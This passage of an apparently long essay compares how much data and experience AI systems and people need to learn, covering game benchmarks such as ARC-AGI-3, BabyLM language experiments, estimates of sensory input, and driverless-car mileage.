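Apart from those in the mathematics tests, the heart recordings and the translations, nearly all of the savings in these experiments were measured by loss. A network that reaches a given loss with 475 times less Python predicts the next piece of code as well as one trained on far more, but nobody checked whether it could write a program that runs. A single wrong symbol can break a program while hardly changing the average loss over thousands of tokens.

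Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, note that two models with the same loss tend to do about equally well on tests, even if one is larger and the other was trained on more data. Predicting how a particular skill will change as the loss falls is much harder. They re-examined 46 tests from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39 percent. On the others, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to show a clear pattern, or showed no trend.

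Some of this irregularity comes from the measurements. On one reading test, scores seemed to have no trend among models with similar losses, but a trend appeared across a wider range of losses. The text used to measure loss also matters. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on ordinary web pages, models trained on one collection of web text looked better on a conversational question-answering test than models trained on another. The order reversed when they measured loss on computer code.

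The effect was uneven in Xu and colleagues' largest network. Hiding random words lowered its loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Its score on a test of yes/no questions rose from 45 to 55 percent, where guessing would get 50, but most of its other test scores changed by less than one percentage point.

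## Unfamiliar games played by people, untrained agents and pretrained models

Language-model experiments mostly measure the benefit of transfer by loss, which is a poor guide to how soon a system can do something new. Unfamiliar video games test this more directly, because researchers can count the actions a player takes before first winning. They can also give the same game to adults with decades of experience of the world, networks that start from random parameters, and language models trained on much of the web.

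### Hiding what people already know

Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, built a simple game in which a character climbs ladders, avoids spikes and an angry pink blob, fetches a key and opens a door. Players, who knew only to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, took 1.8 minutes on average. The researchers then redrew the game to hide familiar cues, without changing its rules or layout, and recruited 120 new people for each version.

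| Change to the picture | Average time |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 minutes |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 minutes |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 minutes |
| Misleading objects, such as a ladder drawn as fire | 6.1 minutes |
| As in the third row, with every platform and ladder different | 7.6 minutes |
| Plain blocks hidden among dummy blocks | 7.7 minutes |
| All visual cues hidden at once | 20 minutes |

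In the original game, nearly everyone fetched the key before going to the door. When the key and door were both plain blocks, only 42 of 120 people reached the key first. In the last version, people wandered almost at random and died 40 times on average, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. So many quit that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the average time of 20 minutes may understate how hard the game was.

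Even these players had a lot of prior knowledge. They still knew that things fall and that the left key moves a character left. This knowledge saves time, since turning the original game on its side or reversing the keys raised the average finishing time to about 3 minutes. The researchers could barely finish the fully disguised game themselves after adding reversed gravity and scrambled keys, even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times. Players presumably also knew that games have goals and that dying is bad, so none of the versions shows a person learning from nothing.

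Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning agent from scratch on a smaller version of the game, because the full one was too hard for it. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 with disguised graphics. The agent took about 4 million actions with either set of graphics. The disguise cut people's advantage from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600. The remaining advantage doesn't prove that people have a better learning algorithm, because they could still use some of what they already knew.

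The agent did need nearly twice as many actions when things that worked the same way no longer looked the same, probably because its convolutional network has a built-in assumption that the same pattern means the same thing everywhere.

Prior knowledge can also hurt performance. In another small game, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed that the princess was the goal and went straight to her. They missed rewards hidden in the empty space, and an agent that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

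### Reasoning models against deep reinforcement learners

A pretrained language model also brings knowledge to a new game, though from text. In *Reason to Play*, Botos, Kumar and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models with 32 people who had learned a set of grid games in a brain scanner. The study counts twelve games, but only seven are different, because two groups of people played six each and five were the same. Each game has nine levels, and later levels introduce new rules. In one game, the player pushes boxes into deadly holes to reach a key and a door, and in another, the player digs tunnels to guide walking creatures to safety. People saw only coloured squares with abstract symbols and had to find out what each one did.

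The reasoning models had no training on these games. At each step they received the colours and positions of the objects as text, along with their own earlier reasoning, then reasoned about what to do and chose an action. Two deep reinforcement learners trained on each game separately. One was a version of the network that first learned to play Atari games, and the other was EfficientZero V2, which plans inside a learned model. The researchers tried 256 combinations of settings for each learner on each game, so careless tuning is unlikely to explain poor results. Another player, EMPA, started with a hand-written list of the kinds of rules such games can have.

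The researchers compared how many steps each player took to first win a level. Their measure is the average distance, on a logarithmic scale, that a player's step counts would have to shift to match people's. The last column below converts this distance to an ordinary ratio, assuming natural logarithms.

| Player | Distance from people | Typical ratio of steps |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, the closest reasoning model | 0.28 | 1.3 |
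| EMPA | 0.49 | 1.6 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, the furthest reasoning model | 0.65 | 1.9 |
| Atari-style network | 3.07 | 22 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 3.22 | 25 |

The comparison leaves out levels that a player never won, so a model can look human by winning a few easy levels at a human pace. Solve rates therefore matter just as much. Counting all nine levels of every game, as the main text does, people solved 75 percent, DeepSeek V3.2 65 percent and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-9B, 11 percent. EMPA solved 64 percent and the Atari-style network 28 percent. V4-Pro's step counts were the closest to people's, but it was not among the top three reasoning models, so it solved at most 55 percent.

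An appendix gives much higher rates, including 87 percent for V3.2 and 50 percent for Qwen3.5-9B, but it apparently favors the models by leaving out levels they never reached. The main text's count is harsh on the models. People moved to the next level after 60 seconds whether or not they had won, but a model had to win twice in a row to advance, so one that got stuck early lost all the later levels.

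The distance for EfficientZero V2 also depends on what counts as experience. Before the real levels, it practised on three easier ones made for each game, and the figure of 3.22 includes this practice. In the appendix, which seems to leave the practice out, it averages 173 steps to a first win, compared with 73 for people. The reasoning models' pretraining counts as zero steps, so the results show how little new experience a pretrained model needs, but not whether it learns more from its total experience than the other systems do.

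After winning a level once, people took a median of 32 steps for each further win, while the reasoning models' medians ranged from 45 to 88. Some models repeated their first winning route exactly, including a useless trip to the locked door before fetching the key, even when they had described a shorter route in their written reasoning. Larger Qwen models did this less, and the DeepSeek models hardly at all.

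The reasoning models' internal representations predicted activity in players' brain scans about ten times better than the deep reinforcement learners' did, though the correlations were at most about 0.1. Giving the models more hints about the rules did not change how well they predicted brain activity, so their advantage probably reflects how they represent the board rather than how they learn.

### A hundred seconds of play

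*PlayTrain* (Truong, Ying and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much experience an untrained network needs. Twenty people played eight games for 100 seconds each, knowing only the controls. Networks were then trained from scratch on the same games with two standard reinforcement learning methods. On six of the eight games, at least one method reached the average human score. This took 1 million steps on a copy of Flappy Bird and 81 million on CoinRun, a platform game. Neither method matched people on a cave-flying game or on VVVVVV, in which the player flips gravity.

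If the games ran at 60 frames a second, a common rate for browser games, 100 seconds of play is 6,000 steps, and the networks needed about 170 times as much play as people on Flappy Bird and 13,500 times as much on CoinRun. These ratios probably overstate how fast people learn, because many adults have already played Flappy Bird, Breakout or Asteroids, three of the eight games. The researchers also didn't tune the methods for each game.

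The extra play takes little time in a simulator. At the speeds Truong and colleagues measured on a machine with four graphics processors, 81 million steps take about four minutes and a million steps take about 15 seconds.

### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a player

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games designed to measure how efficiently a system learns something new. The games use a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells that changes only when the player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3*). The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal. The designers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable pictures such as door keys, and similarity to existing games, so players can draw only on basic knowledge about objects, geometry, simple physics and other agents.

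Ten members of the public tried each candidate game for the first time, and the designers considered it only if at least two of them finished it. The human baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions among those who completed it. An AI system's score for a level is

(human actions / AI actions)²

A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. A system more efficient than people gets only a small bonus. Later levels count more, so in a five-level game the first level contributes 1/15 of the score and the last contributes a third. Reasoning and other internal steps don't count as actions.

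A score of 60 percent could therefore mean that a system finished every game using about 30 percent more actions than people did, or that it matched people on some games and failed on others. The claim that people can solve every game means only that some people solved each one, so a typical person might not solve them all.

### From under 1 percent to 100

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 percent. A model that completed only the first of five levels in every game, as efficiently as people, would have scored about 7 percent.

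The setup around the model mattered a lot. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write in its replies. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did far better when it kept its earlier reasoning and compressed long histories. With these changes, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first.

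ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports results for both the standard setup and an adapted one that preserves reasoning in this way. For November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* quotes ARC Prize's results for the next version of Astra, and his *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* gives the score for Anthropic's latest model.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
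|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | – |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, evidently in the adapted setup. It wrote each game's rules in its own compact shorthand, which it used to plan and to keep track of the game's state.

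*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) correctly attributes the last 37 points to the setup, but its title goes too far, since scores in the standard setup had already risen from under 1 percent to 62.7 percent in six months. The adapted setup also gives the model no information about the games. It lets the model keep its reasoning from a few moves ago, as any human player can. The standard setup is still useful for comparing models from different companies under the same conditions.

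Smaller open models have improved too. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the competition's results, published on December 4. Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 part with 72.56 percent, using a system that can run without an internet connection. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard with an open language model on one graphics processor in nine hours. It tested guesses about the rules with short bursts of actions and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs. Its parameters were not trained on the test games.

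### How often a network has to see a rule

The ARC-AGI-3 score combines learning the rules, finding the goal and planning. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measures only rule learning. It uses the code of 20 public games to identify 69 rules that apply repeatedly, such as one that rotates a piece, and counts each time a rule takes effect as one exposure.

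The researchers trained a small world model with 35 million parameters on recordings of people playing some of the games, and tested it on recordings of other games. At each step, the model predicted the next picture, then updated its parameters using the real one. The researchers scored only the cells that each rule changed, because a program that copies the last picture gets 98.8 percent of all cells right. They counted a rule as learned once the model's average accuracy over all exposures so far reached 70 percent and stayed at or above that level.

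The model learned 20 percent of the rules within 10 exposures, 50 percent within 36 and 62 percent within 100. Onoda and colleagues consider this slow because people can learn to play a whole unfamiliar game within a few hundred actions.

Their experiment also compares the same network with and without pretraining, which the comparisons of reasoning models with deep reinforcement learners don't do.

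| Version of the network | Average accuracy up to exposure 10 | Average accuracy up to exposure 100 | Rules never learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, and learning during the game | 53% | 74% | 31% |
| Starting from random parameters | 16% | 37% | 76% |
| Pretrained, with no learning during the game | 18% | 18% | 96% |

Pretraining on other games therefore helped mainly by making the network learn faster. Without further learning, pretraining barely helped it predict the rules of a new game.

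A general language model, Qwen3.8-Flash, also predicted the next picture from the history of the game, with its parameters fixed. It was the best of the alternatives but learned fewer than half as many rules within 100 exposures. Frieder's successful agent used a model from the same family, but it had to work out enough of the rules to win rather than predict exact cells, and it could also write and test programs.

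The small model's knowledge had gaps as well. After seeing a piece move up, it predicted the same move from a new place better than it predicted a first move to the left, although someone who understood the rule would find both easy.

Knowing the rules isn't enough to play well, either. Onoda and colleagues used the network's predictions to guide a simple program that seeks out new situations. This raised the program's score from 0.17 to 0.52 on the official scale of 0 to 100, and even with perfect predictions it scored only 1.44. The rule that ends a level takes effect only once per level, so a player has to work out the goal from very few examples. The researchers left that rule out of their count.

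### What else could explain the models' success

The control experiment with the small world model supports the idea that pretraining closes the gap between machines and people by giving machines the prior knowledge people have. But the results for large models have several other possible explanations.

One caveat is that the models in *Reason to Play* didn't have to interpret images, because they received exact coordinates as text. This can't explain their lead over the deep reinforcement learners, which got equally tidy input with a separate layer for each type of object, but it may have mattered in the comparison with people. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) shows how badly things can go when a language model has to interpret pictures of a game. The agent misread what had changed between pictures and built a consistent but false account of the rules, which a second language model, acting as judge,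 approved. The agent finished its list of things to learn in about 32 actions, compared with a reported 1,600 to 3,000 for other systems. But it then won no levels, so the low number of actions isn't evidence of fast learning.

The models in *Reason to Play* also got hints, since the main results come from a prompt that describes how grid games usually work. In one recorded run without these hints, where the prompt gave only the possible actions and the reply format, DeepSeek V3.2 still worked out which square it controlled and won its first level in about 33 steps. In the standard ARC-AGI-3 prompt, models are told little more than that they are playing a game and should win.

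That recorded run used a game modelled on *The Legend of Zelda*, and two of the other games imitate *Lemmings* and *Plaque Attack*. A model trained on text about thousands of games will soon guess that one coloured square is a key and another a door, much as people did in Dubey's original game. Botos and colleagues acknowledge that they can't control for what was in the training data. High scores on ARC-AGI-3 are better evidence of learning during play, because its designers avoided such familiar patterns.

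However, developers can practise for ARC-AGI-3 itself. It has 25 public games, and a company could generate many more like them. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that this kind of practice, intended or not, affected its two earlier tests. While solving a puzzle from one of these tests, Google's Gemini 3 used the test's numbering of colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned.

The private games are harder than the public ones and deliberately different, so memorised solutions shouldn't help much. A setup that researchers designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of another game but left it at 0 on a different one. General practice could still help a lot, as it did for the small world model. The scores don't show how much of Astra's improvement came from such practice and how much from broader training.

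Finally, the models use a lot of computation for each action. In the Zelda run, V3.2 wrote about 12,000 characters of reasoning before its first move. The GPT-6 Astra run that scored 99.9 percent cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games in that part of the test, while the people who set the baseline received at most about $21 per game. But spending more on each action can lower the total cost. In the standard setup, Astra cost $48,090 and scored 38.6 percent at the medium reasoning setting. At the maximum setting it needed fewer actions, so it cost $26,098, and it scored 62.7 percent.

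Botos and colleagues also tested the models with reasoning turned off and only past observations and actions in the input. V3.2 solved 18 percent of levels under these conditions instead of 65 percent, with the same pretrained parameters. Pretraining seems to save many actions in a new game only if the model also does a lot of computation to apply what it learned.

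## How much data people and AI models take in

GPT-6 Astra needs fewer actions than most people to win an unfamiliar game, but it has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Dwarkesh Patel estimates how much more. Patel assumes that people hear and read about 2,000 words an hour. For someone awake 16 hours a day, that makes

2,000 × 16 × 365 × 18 ≈ 210 million words

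by the age of 18. Patel rounds this to 200 million tokens and puts leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the person's total, and 200 trillion is a million times. Patel concludes that people are thousands to millions of times more sample-efficient than these models.

The human total may be several times too high. The LessWrong post *dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* cites recordings of children under four that suggest they hear a few million adult words a year, while Patel's rate gives about 12 million. An error of that size would be small compared with a factor of 50,000.

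More importantly, the ratio compares how much each learner took in, not how much each needed to reach the same level. Models learn law, organic chemistry and dozens of languages from their trillions of tokens, and nobody learns all that from 200 million words. In *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern notes that even a weak language model from 2024 knows about far more subjects than any person. Gwern adds that GPT-2, a small model from 2019, already seems to predict the next token better than people do. If people never reach the model's level on that task, we can't compare how much data each needs to get there. Patel's figure makes more sense for general abilities, such as reasoning through a new problem, which people have after 200 million words.

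### What the eye adds

Children also learn from what they see. A child who hears the word "zebra" already knows about animals and stripes, and only has to connect the word to something familiar. A model trained on text alone has to learn what a zebra is from other words.

Estimates of how much data the eyes send to the brain differ more than tenfold. The AI researcher Yann LeCun multiplied 2 million optic nerve fibres by 10 bytes a second per fibre. Extended to age 12, this gives about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. The LessWrong post uses a lower estimate of about 10 bits a second per fibre, instead of LeCun's 80, based on recordings from guinea-pig retinas. It also allows for the overlap between what the two eyes see, which brings the total to about 300 terabytes.

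The table compares these figures with 40 trillion tokens, the largest text collection the post lists for an open model. At two bytes a token, that is 80 terabytes.

| What counts as the person's input | Person's total | Model's total divided by the person's |
|---|---|---|
| Words, by age 18 | 200 million tokens | 200,000 |
| All senses, by age 18, within Patel's range | 100 billion tokens | 400 |
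| Output of the eyes, by age 12, low estimate | 300 terabytes | 1/4 |
| Output of the eyes, by age 12, high estimate | 3.5 petabytes | 1/43 |

LeCun compared his estimate with only 10 trillion tokens, which would mean the child takes in about 170 times as much data. The post's own best guess is 15 times as much, but that figure comes from compressing the text to its information content without fully doing the same for vision.

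Counting vision can therefore turn a 200,000-fold shortage into a surplus, depending on how much data a second of vision counts as. By the low estimate, the eyes send about 12 million bits a second, whereas 100 billion tokens over 18 years is about 260 tokens per waking second. Gwern considers the raw bit rate meaningless because most of the input is predictable, as when someone sits in a room and stares at a screen. Estimates of a picture's content usually come to a few hundred or a few thousand tokens. That supports a figure closer to Patel's, by which models still take in hundreds of times more data than people. Steven Byrnes, commenting on the post, adds that a fair count would also include the pictures that leading models train on.

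### Training a network on a child's share of words

Researchers can also give a network about as many words as a child hears and test what it learns. The BabyLM Challenge has invited teams to do this since 2023. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main tracks, one limited to 10 million words and the other to 100 million, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. The organisers supply a mixture of speech to children, other conversations, children's stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles.

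The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50 percent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) compares results across the field. The best model it covers, GPT-BERT, scored 81 percent after training on 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual adults score about 90 percent.

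Some entries in the 2025 challenge did about as well on BLiMP as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama trained on trillions of tokens. A network evidently doesn't need that much data to learn ordinary grammar, so a large part of Patel's ratio must come from learning other things, such as facts about the world.

Neural networks have trouble learning some rarer constructions. To turn "The boy who is smiling is happy" into a question, a speaker has to move the second "is", because the first belongs to the description of the boy. Children learn this although they seldom hear examples that would rule out moving the first one. The linguist Noam Chomsky argued from such cases that people are born with constraints on the grammars they consider. Several studies suggest that children process syntax like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words. In the studies that Bazin and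 colleagues review, networks trained on up to 50 million words hardly beat chance at forming questions, and more data didn't help.

The small models also lack robust in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, which makes large models quick learners. Charpentier and colleagues considered testing the small models with plain prompts instead of fine-tuning them for each task, but concluded that this ability doesn't emerge robustly from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the necessary mechanism developed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 25 times the size of the larger BabyLM collection. People can learn from a few examples long before they have heard that many words. This difference between people and machines seems more important than the few points that separate GPT-BERT from adults on BLiMP.

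Recent progress has been slow. In 2025, no entry in the 100-million-word track had a better overall score than a version of the previous year's winner. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced a new track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English BLiMP score on that track's leaderboard in May 2026 was 80.75 percent. It also reports that a French-only model scored 85.97 percent on a French counterpart of the test. The two tests use different sentences, so the higher score doesn't necessarily mean the French model is a better learner.

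The organisers, Wilcox et al. (2025), conclude that networks can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way people might. Their critics, Bazin and colleagues, think the results are too uneven to show that syntax is learnable without innate constraints. They also object that most networks go through the text several times. A network that makes ten passes over 100 million words trains on a billion words in total, while a child hears each utterance only once.

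### What eight children heard

A study published in *Science* in November 2026 used sound instead of text. Uri Hasson's team at Princeton recorded the speech around eight children during their first thousand days and trained a separate model from scratch on each child's recordings. Кузнецова–Фантони (2026) describes the method in *Нейросеть обучили по аудиозаписям тысячи дней из языковой среды младенцев*, an article for a Russian science magazine. One part of each model cut the sound into 20-millisecond pieces, and another learned to predict what came next. Each model was trained on the days in order, with each day's recordings repeated in the evening to imitate sleep's effect on memory.

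The models took about one simulated year to learn the sounds of English. They then learned several thousand words at almost the same rate as real children. Models that received only part of a child's recordings learned far fewer words, probably because a word has to recur often before a model learns it. Models without the evening repetition learned poorly even with a lot of daytime input.

This is closer to a child's situation than BabyLM is, because a baby has to find the words in continuous sound. But a model that gets only sound can't connect the word "cup" to a cup. The result shows that the recordings contain enough information to pick out words, which is only part of what a three-year-old knows about language. The team plans to add gestures and facial expressions.

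### Evolution and the size of the genome

If a network can learn grammar from 100 million words but can't become a quick general learner, people must have some other advantage. Many suggest that this advantage comes from evolution, which served as pretraining. Patel replies that the genome is too small to hold the result. Its roughly 3 billion letters each have four possible values, so it can store at most 750 megabytes. (Patel says 3 gigabytes, which counts a full byte for each letter.) A brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, the connections between nerve cells, or 25,000 for every bit in the genome. The genome therefore can't list the strength of each connection the way a pretrained model's file lists its parameters. Patel thinks evolution found good settings and goals for learning, but the connections still have to form during life.

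That objection limits what evolution could have supplied, but it doesn't show that its contribution was small. In the papaya example from learning theory, cutting the list of candidate rules from 2^1000 to 2^50 takes only 950 bits and reduces the examples needed from 70,000 to 3,900. A genome can hold millions of times as much information, though only part of it concerns the brain, and nobody knows how much of it narrows the options for learning in this way.

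### What blind and deaf people show

Any explanation of the gap based on the senses has to account for people who lack sight or hearing. Patel argues that blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else, so billions of tokens of sights and sounds can't be what makes people intelligent. Byrnes makes the same point about people born blind and deafblind people.

The strength of this point depends on how much data the other senses deliver. Byrnes recalls, without having checked, that vision supplies over 99 percent of the data reaching the brain. If so, on the low estimate for the eyes, a blind child would receive about 3 terabytes by age 12, far less than the model's 80 terabytes of text. But the other senses might add as much data as the eyes do, according to a guess in the LessWrong post. In that case, a blind child still takes in several times as much data as the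 model.

People can also learn by touch much of what they learn by sight, such as that a cup keeps its shape and falls when you let go. The abilities of blind people show that nobody needs sight to become intelligent, but they don't show that a learner could do without contact with the physical world.

Patel adds that deaf people who sign and read take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, but gives no count. Signing is also language, so a deaf child in a signing family may take in as much language as a hearing child.

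Some evidence suggests that pictures make words easier to learn. Scientific American reports that Brenden Lake and colleagues trained a general-purpose network on 61 hours of video from a camera on one child's head, paired with a transcript of the speech. The network learned from this messy data to match words to what they refer to. But Gwern notes that combining text with images hasn't greatly changed how quickly models improve with data, and that training on robots' experience hasn't helped with other tasks.

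### Brain size

Larger networks learn more from each sample, and the brain may be larger than any model. Outsiders guess that leading models have 5 to 10 trillion parameters. The brain has 100 to 150 trillion synapses, so if one synapse is equivalent to one parameter, the brain is 10 to 30 times as large. According to the LessWrong post, this makes sense because an animal can gather only a lifetime's worth of data, so it benefits from a huge network that learns a lot from each experience. AI developers have had plenty of text but expensive computers, so they have built smaller networks and trained them on more data.

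Patel objects that making a network larger can't reduce the data it needs by enough. According to the Chinchilla formula, even an infinitely large network would still need about a tenth of the data. Because this limit already assumes infinitely many parameters, it would hold even if one synapse is equivalent to many parameters, as some neuroscientists think.

A better training method might let models benefit more from size than the formula predicts, but the biological evidence for this explanation is mixed. Gwern points out that some children develop surprisingly well after surgeons remove half the brain, and that ravens and parrots are remarkably clever with very small brains. If size were the main reason people learn efficiently, losing half the brain should impair these children more than it does.

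### Rewards, curiosity and replay

Adam Marblestone, a neuroscience researcher, suggested on Patel's podcast that the most valuable thing to come out of evolution was a set of goals. Hunger, pain, curiosity and the wish for approval direct a child's attention to what is worth learning. A list of such drives could easily fit in the genome. In support, the LessWrong post cites Agent57, a program with a built-in reward for novelty. It beat the standard human score on all 57 games in an Atari test set, including Montezuma's Revenge, where random play earns almost nothing. This shows that curiosity can help a program learn a game where points are hard to find, but not how much it reduces the data needed. Other drives may be harder to copy, because evolution refined them over hundreds of millions of years. According to the post, Byrnes doesn't think rewards explain most of the gap either.

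Children also choose what to look at and ask about. The Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots* says that a person who learned language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years, and presents a new framework to explain why children learn so much faster. In Lancaster University's *Why toddlers are better than AI at learning language*, the psychologist Gert Westermann says toddlers learn language easily because they take an active part in a rich social and physical world. In theory, choosing can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. The newcomer who picks which papayas to taste needs seven instead of 530.

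But real children don't seem to choose nearly that well. Gwern observes that they watch the same video hundreds of times and explore a new game largely at random, so an adult would learn the game much faster. Some of this may help children learn, since Hasson's models needed a lot of repetition. Attempts to give models a child's advantages have had little success so far. Ordering BabyLM texts from easy to hard has not helped consistently, and having a small model learn from a larger model's feedback has worked less well than training it on ordinary text.

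A person might also get more from each experience by practising in imagination, as EfficientZero V2 does inside its world model. Byrnes objects that imagined practice displaces real experience, but this doesn't apply to sleep, when there is little real experience to displace. At the original speed, though, eight hours of sleep could replay only half of a 16-hour day. To explain a factor of hundreds, the brain would have to replay experiences far faster than they happened, or learn much more from each replay than a network does from another pass over its text.

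### Is the gap real?

Patel also argues that each further skill takes a lot of data even after pretraining, an argument that doesn't depend on how anyone counts sensory data. As Patel points out, an experienced programmer doesn't need 100 professors to learn another programming language, but AI companies pay at least hundreds of experts per skill to write worked examples and grading guides. A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model in reinforcement learning attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. The model can learn from these attempts only if some succeed, so it has to train on the experts' examples first.

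*dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, which appeared before Patel's essay, argues the opposite. It attributes most of the gap to comparisons between people with years of experience and networks that start from random parameters, or between a child who can see and a model that has only text. Once a model has good representations, it can learn a new notation from one example or use unfamiliar software after reading the manual once. The post argues that known methods, such as world models, replay and artificial data, can mostly close whatever gap remains, but that they usually require more computation.

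One method is to find pairs of related documents in the training text and train a model to write one from the other. The model then writes new documents on the same subjects from different angles. In the best case, adding these to the training data gave about 60 percent of the improvement that 20 times as much real text would have given.

The two sides are partly describing different things. Picking up a notation adds little to what a model knows, while Patel is thinking of doing a whole job reliably. People also learn notations in minutes but take years to become accountants. Company spending is also weak evidence of how much data a skill requires, because a company that sells one model to millions of customers can profit from training examples that improve it only slightly.

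The post's claim about computation goes well beyond what experiments have shown. On ordinary text, the largest measured reduction in the data needed from unlimited computation is about tenfold, while Patel's count of what the senses take in leaves a gap of around 400-fold. Training on grids of symbols before language, another of the post's main examples, lost its advantage when Stern and colleagues corrected the network's starting values. ARC-AGI-3 is better evidence for the post, since pretrained models now learn unfamiliar games in about as many actions as people do, but nobody outside the companies knows how much the models had practised on similar games.

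### A missing algorithm or a different way of training

Byrnes accepts that it is unfair to compare a teenager's driving lessons with a car company's entire dataset, but he argues that the brain learns better even when the data are equal. No existing algorithm, he says, could spend 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one could, someone would have used it, because that would have been much easier than what the car companies did. He expects an algorithm with this ability to involve planning with a learned model of the world, and guesses that it could train a human-level system on one gaming graphics card.

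The post's author agrees that some ideas are missing but expects them to resemble current methods and to need at least a thousand times more computation than that. The author gives a 60 percent chance that a greatly enlarged EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. An experiment could test this disagreement, but it would be expensive. Researchers have proposed many learning rules that nerve cells could plausibly follow, but Gwern notes that so far these have at best matched backpropagation. That record doesn't support Byrnes's view, but it doesn't refute it either, because theّ piece he thinks is missing is a whole system for planning and learning.

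Gwern suggests keeping the networks but training them differently. Developers would train a network far too large for its data on a small, varied and carefully filtered collection, changing its parameters in unusually large steps. With small steps, a network can settle into a solution that memorises its examples. Large steps would keep moving it out of such solutions until it reached one that also works for new cases. The network would perform badly for most of its training, then improve suddenly.

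Like a person, such a learner would remember few of its examples word for word, develop in spurts and be hard to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Gwern calls the proposal speculative and says it could be tested by training a model with several trillion parameters for relatively few steps, then trying it on arithmetic and deliberately misleading images. The nearest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who used strong weight decay on oversized networks and estimate that it reduces the data needed by at most a little over half.

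### Too many differences at once

An adult and a language model differ in size, senses, learning rule, goals, body and inherited knowledge, and they end up good at different things. The ratio of their totals can't show how much each difference contributes. The explanations also overlap. Curiosity, for example, is an inherited reward that works by changing what a child chooses to look at. Because of this overlap, nobody can split the factor of 400 into a separate factor for each explanation and expect them to multiply back to 400.

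Equalising the number of words still leaves other differences between people and networks. With so little data, what a network learns depends mostly on its design and training method, as *Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) points out. A BabyLM model may therefore fail at questions only because of its particular design. Bazin and colleagues found a sign that networks learn differently from children, who could hardly learn to talk from an encyclopedia. A network trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children did no better on BLiMP than one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia.

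Researchers can change one thing at a time in a network, as Hasson's team did when it left out the evening repetition, but they can't measure how many more words a child would need without sleep or curiosity.

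## What a new domain costs in deployed systems

A system that people pay for has to work reliably, which takes more training than working in a laboratory. Companies that have taken a system from one domain to the next therefore have some evidence of the full effort each domain required. The record is clearest for driverless taxis because their developers announce when service opens in each city. The evidence on robots and on language models for office work is rougher.

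### Two hundred million miles or twenty hours

Waymo's taxis had driven over 200 million miles without a driver by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Tesla's customers have driven about 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software, which a person has to supervise. *The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, which is 600 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's taxis have driven over 300,000 times that distance, and Tesla's customers about 17 million times.

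Dwarkesh Patel argues that the companies needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even counting the teenager's first 16 years as practice. Those years contain about 93,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Tesla's miles would take 400 million hours, roughly 4,000 times as long, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's would take 8 million hours, only about 86 times as long. Waymo's data falls within the range only if one includes its tens of billions of simulated miles.

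These totals also don't show how many miles the software needed. Waymo reported more than 100 million driverless miles in November 2025 and more than 200 million the following August, and it was selling rides throughout. The company can learn about rare events from these trips, but it would have made them anyway.

### The computer in the car

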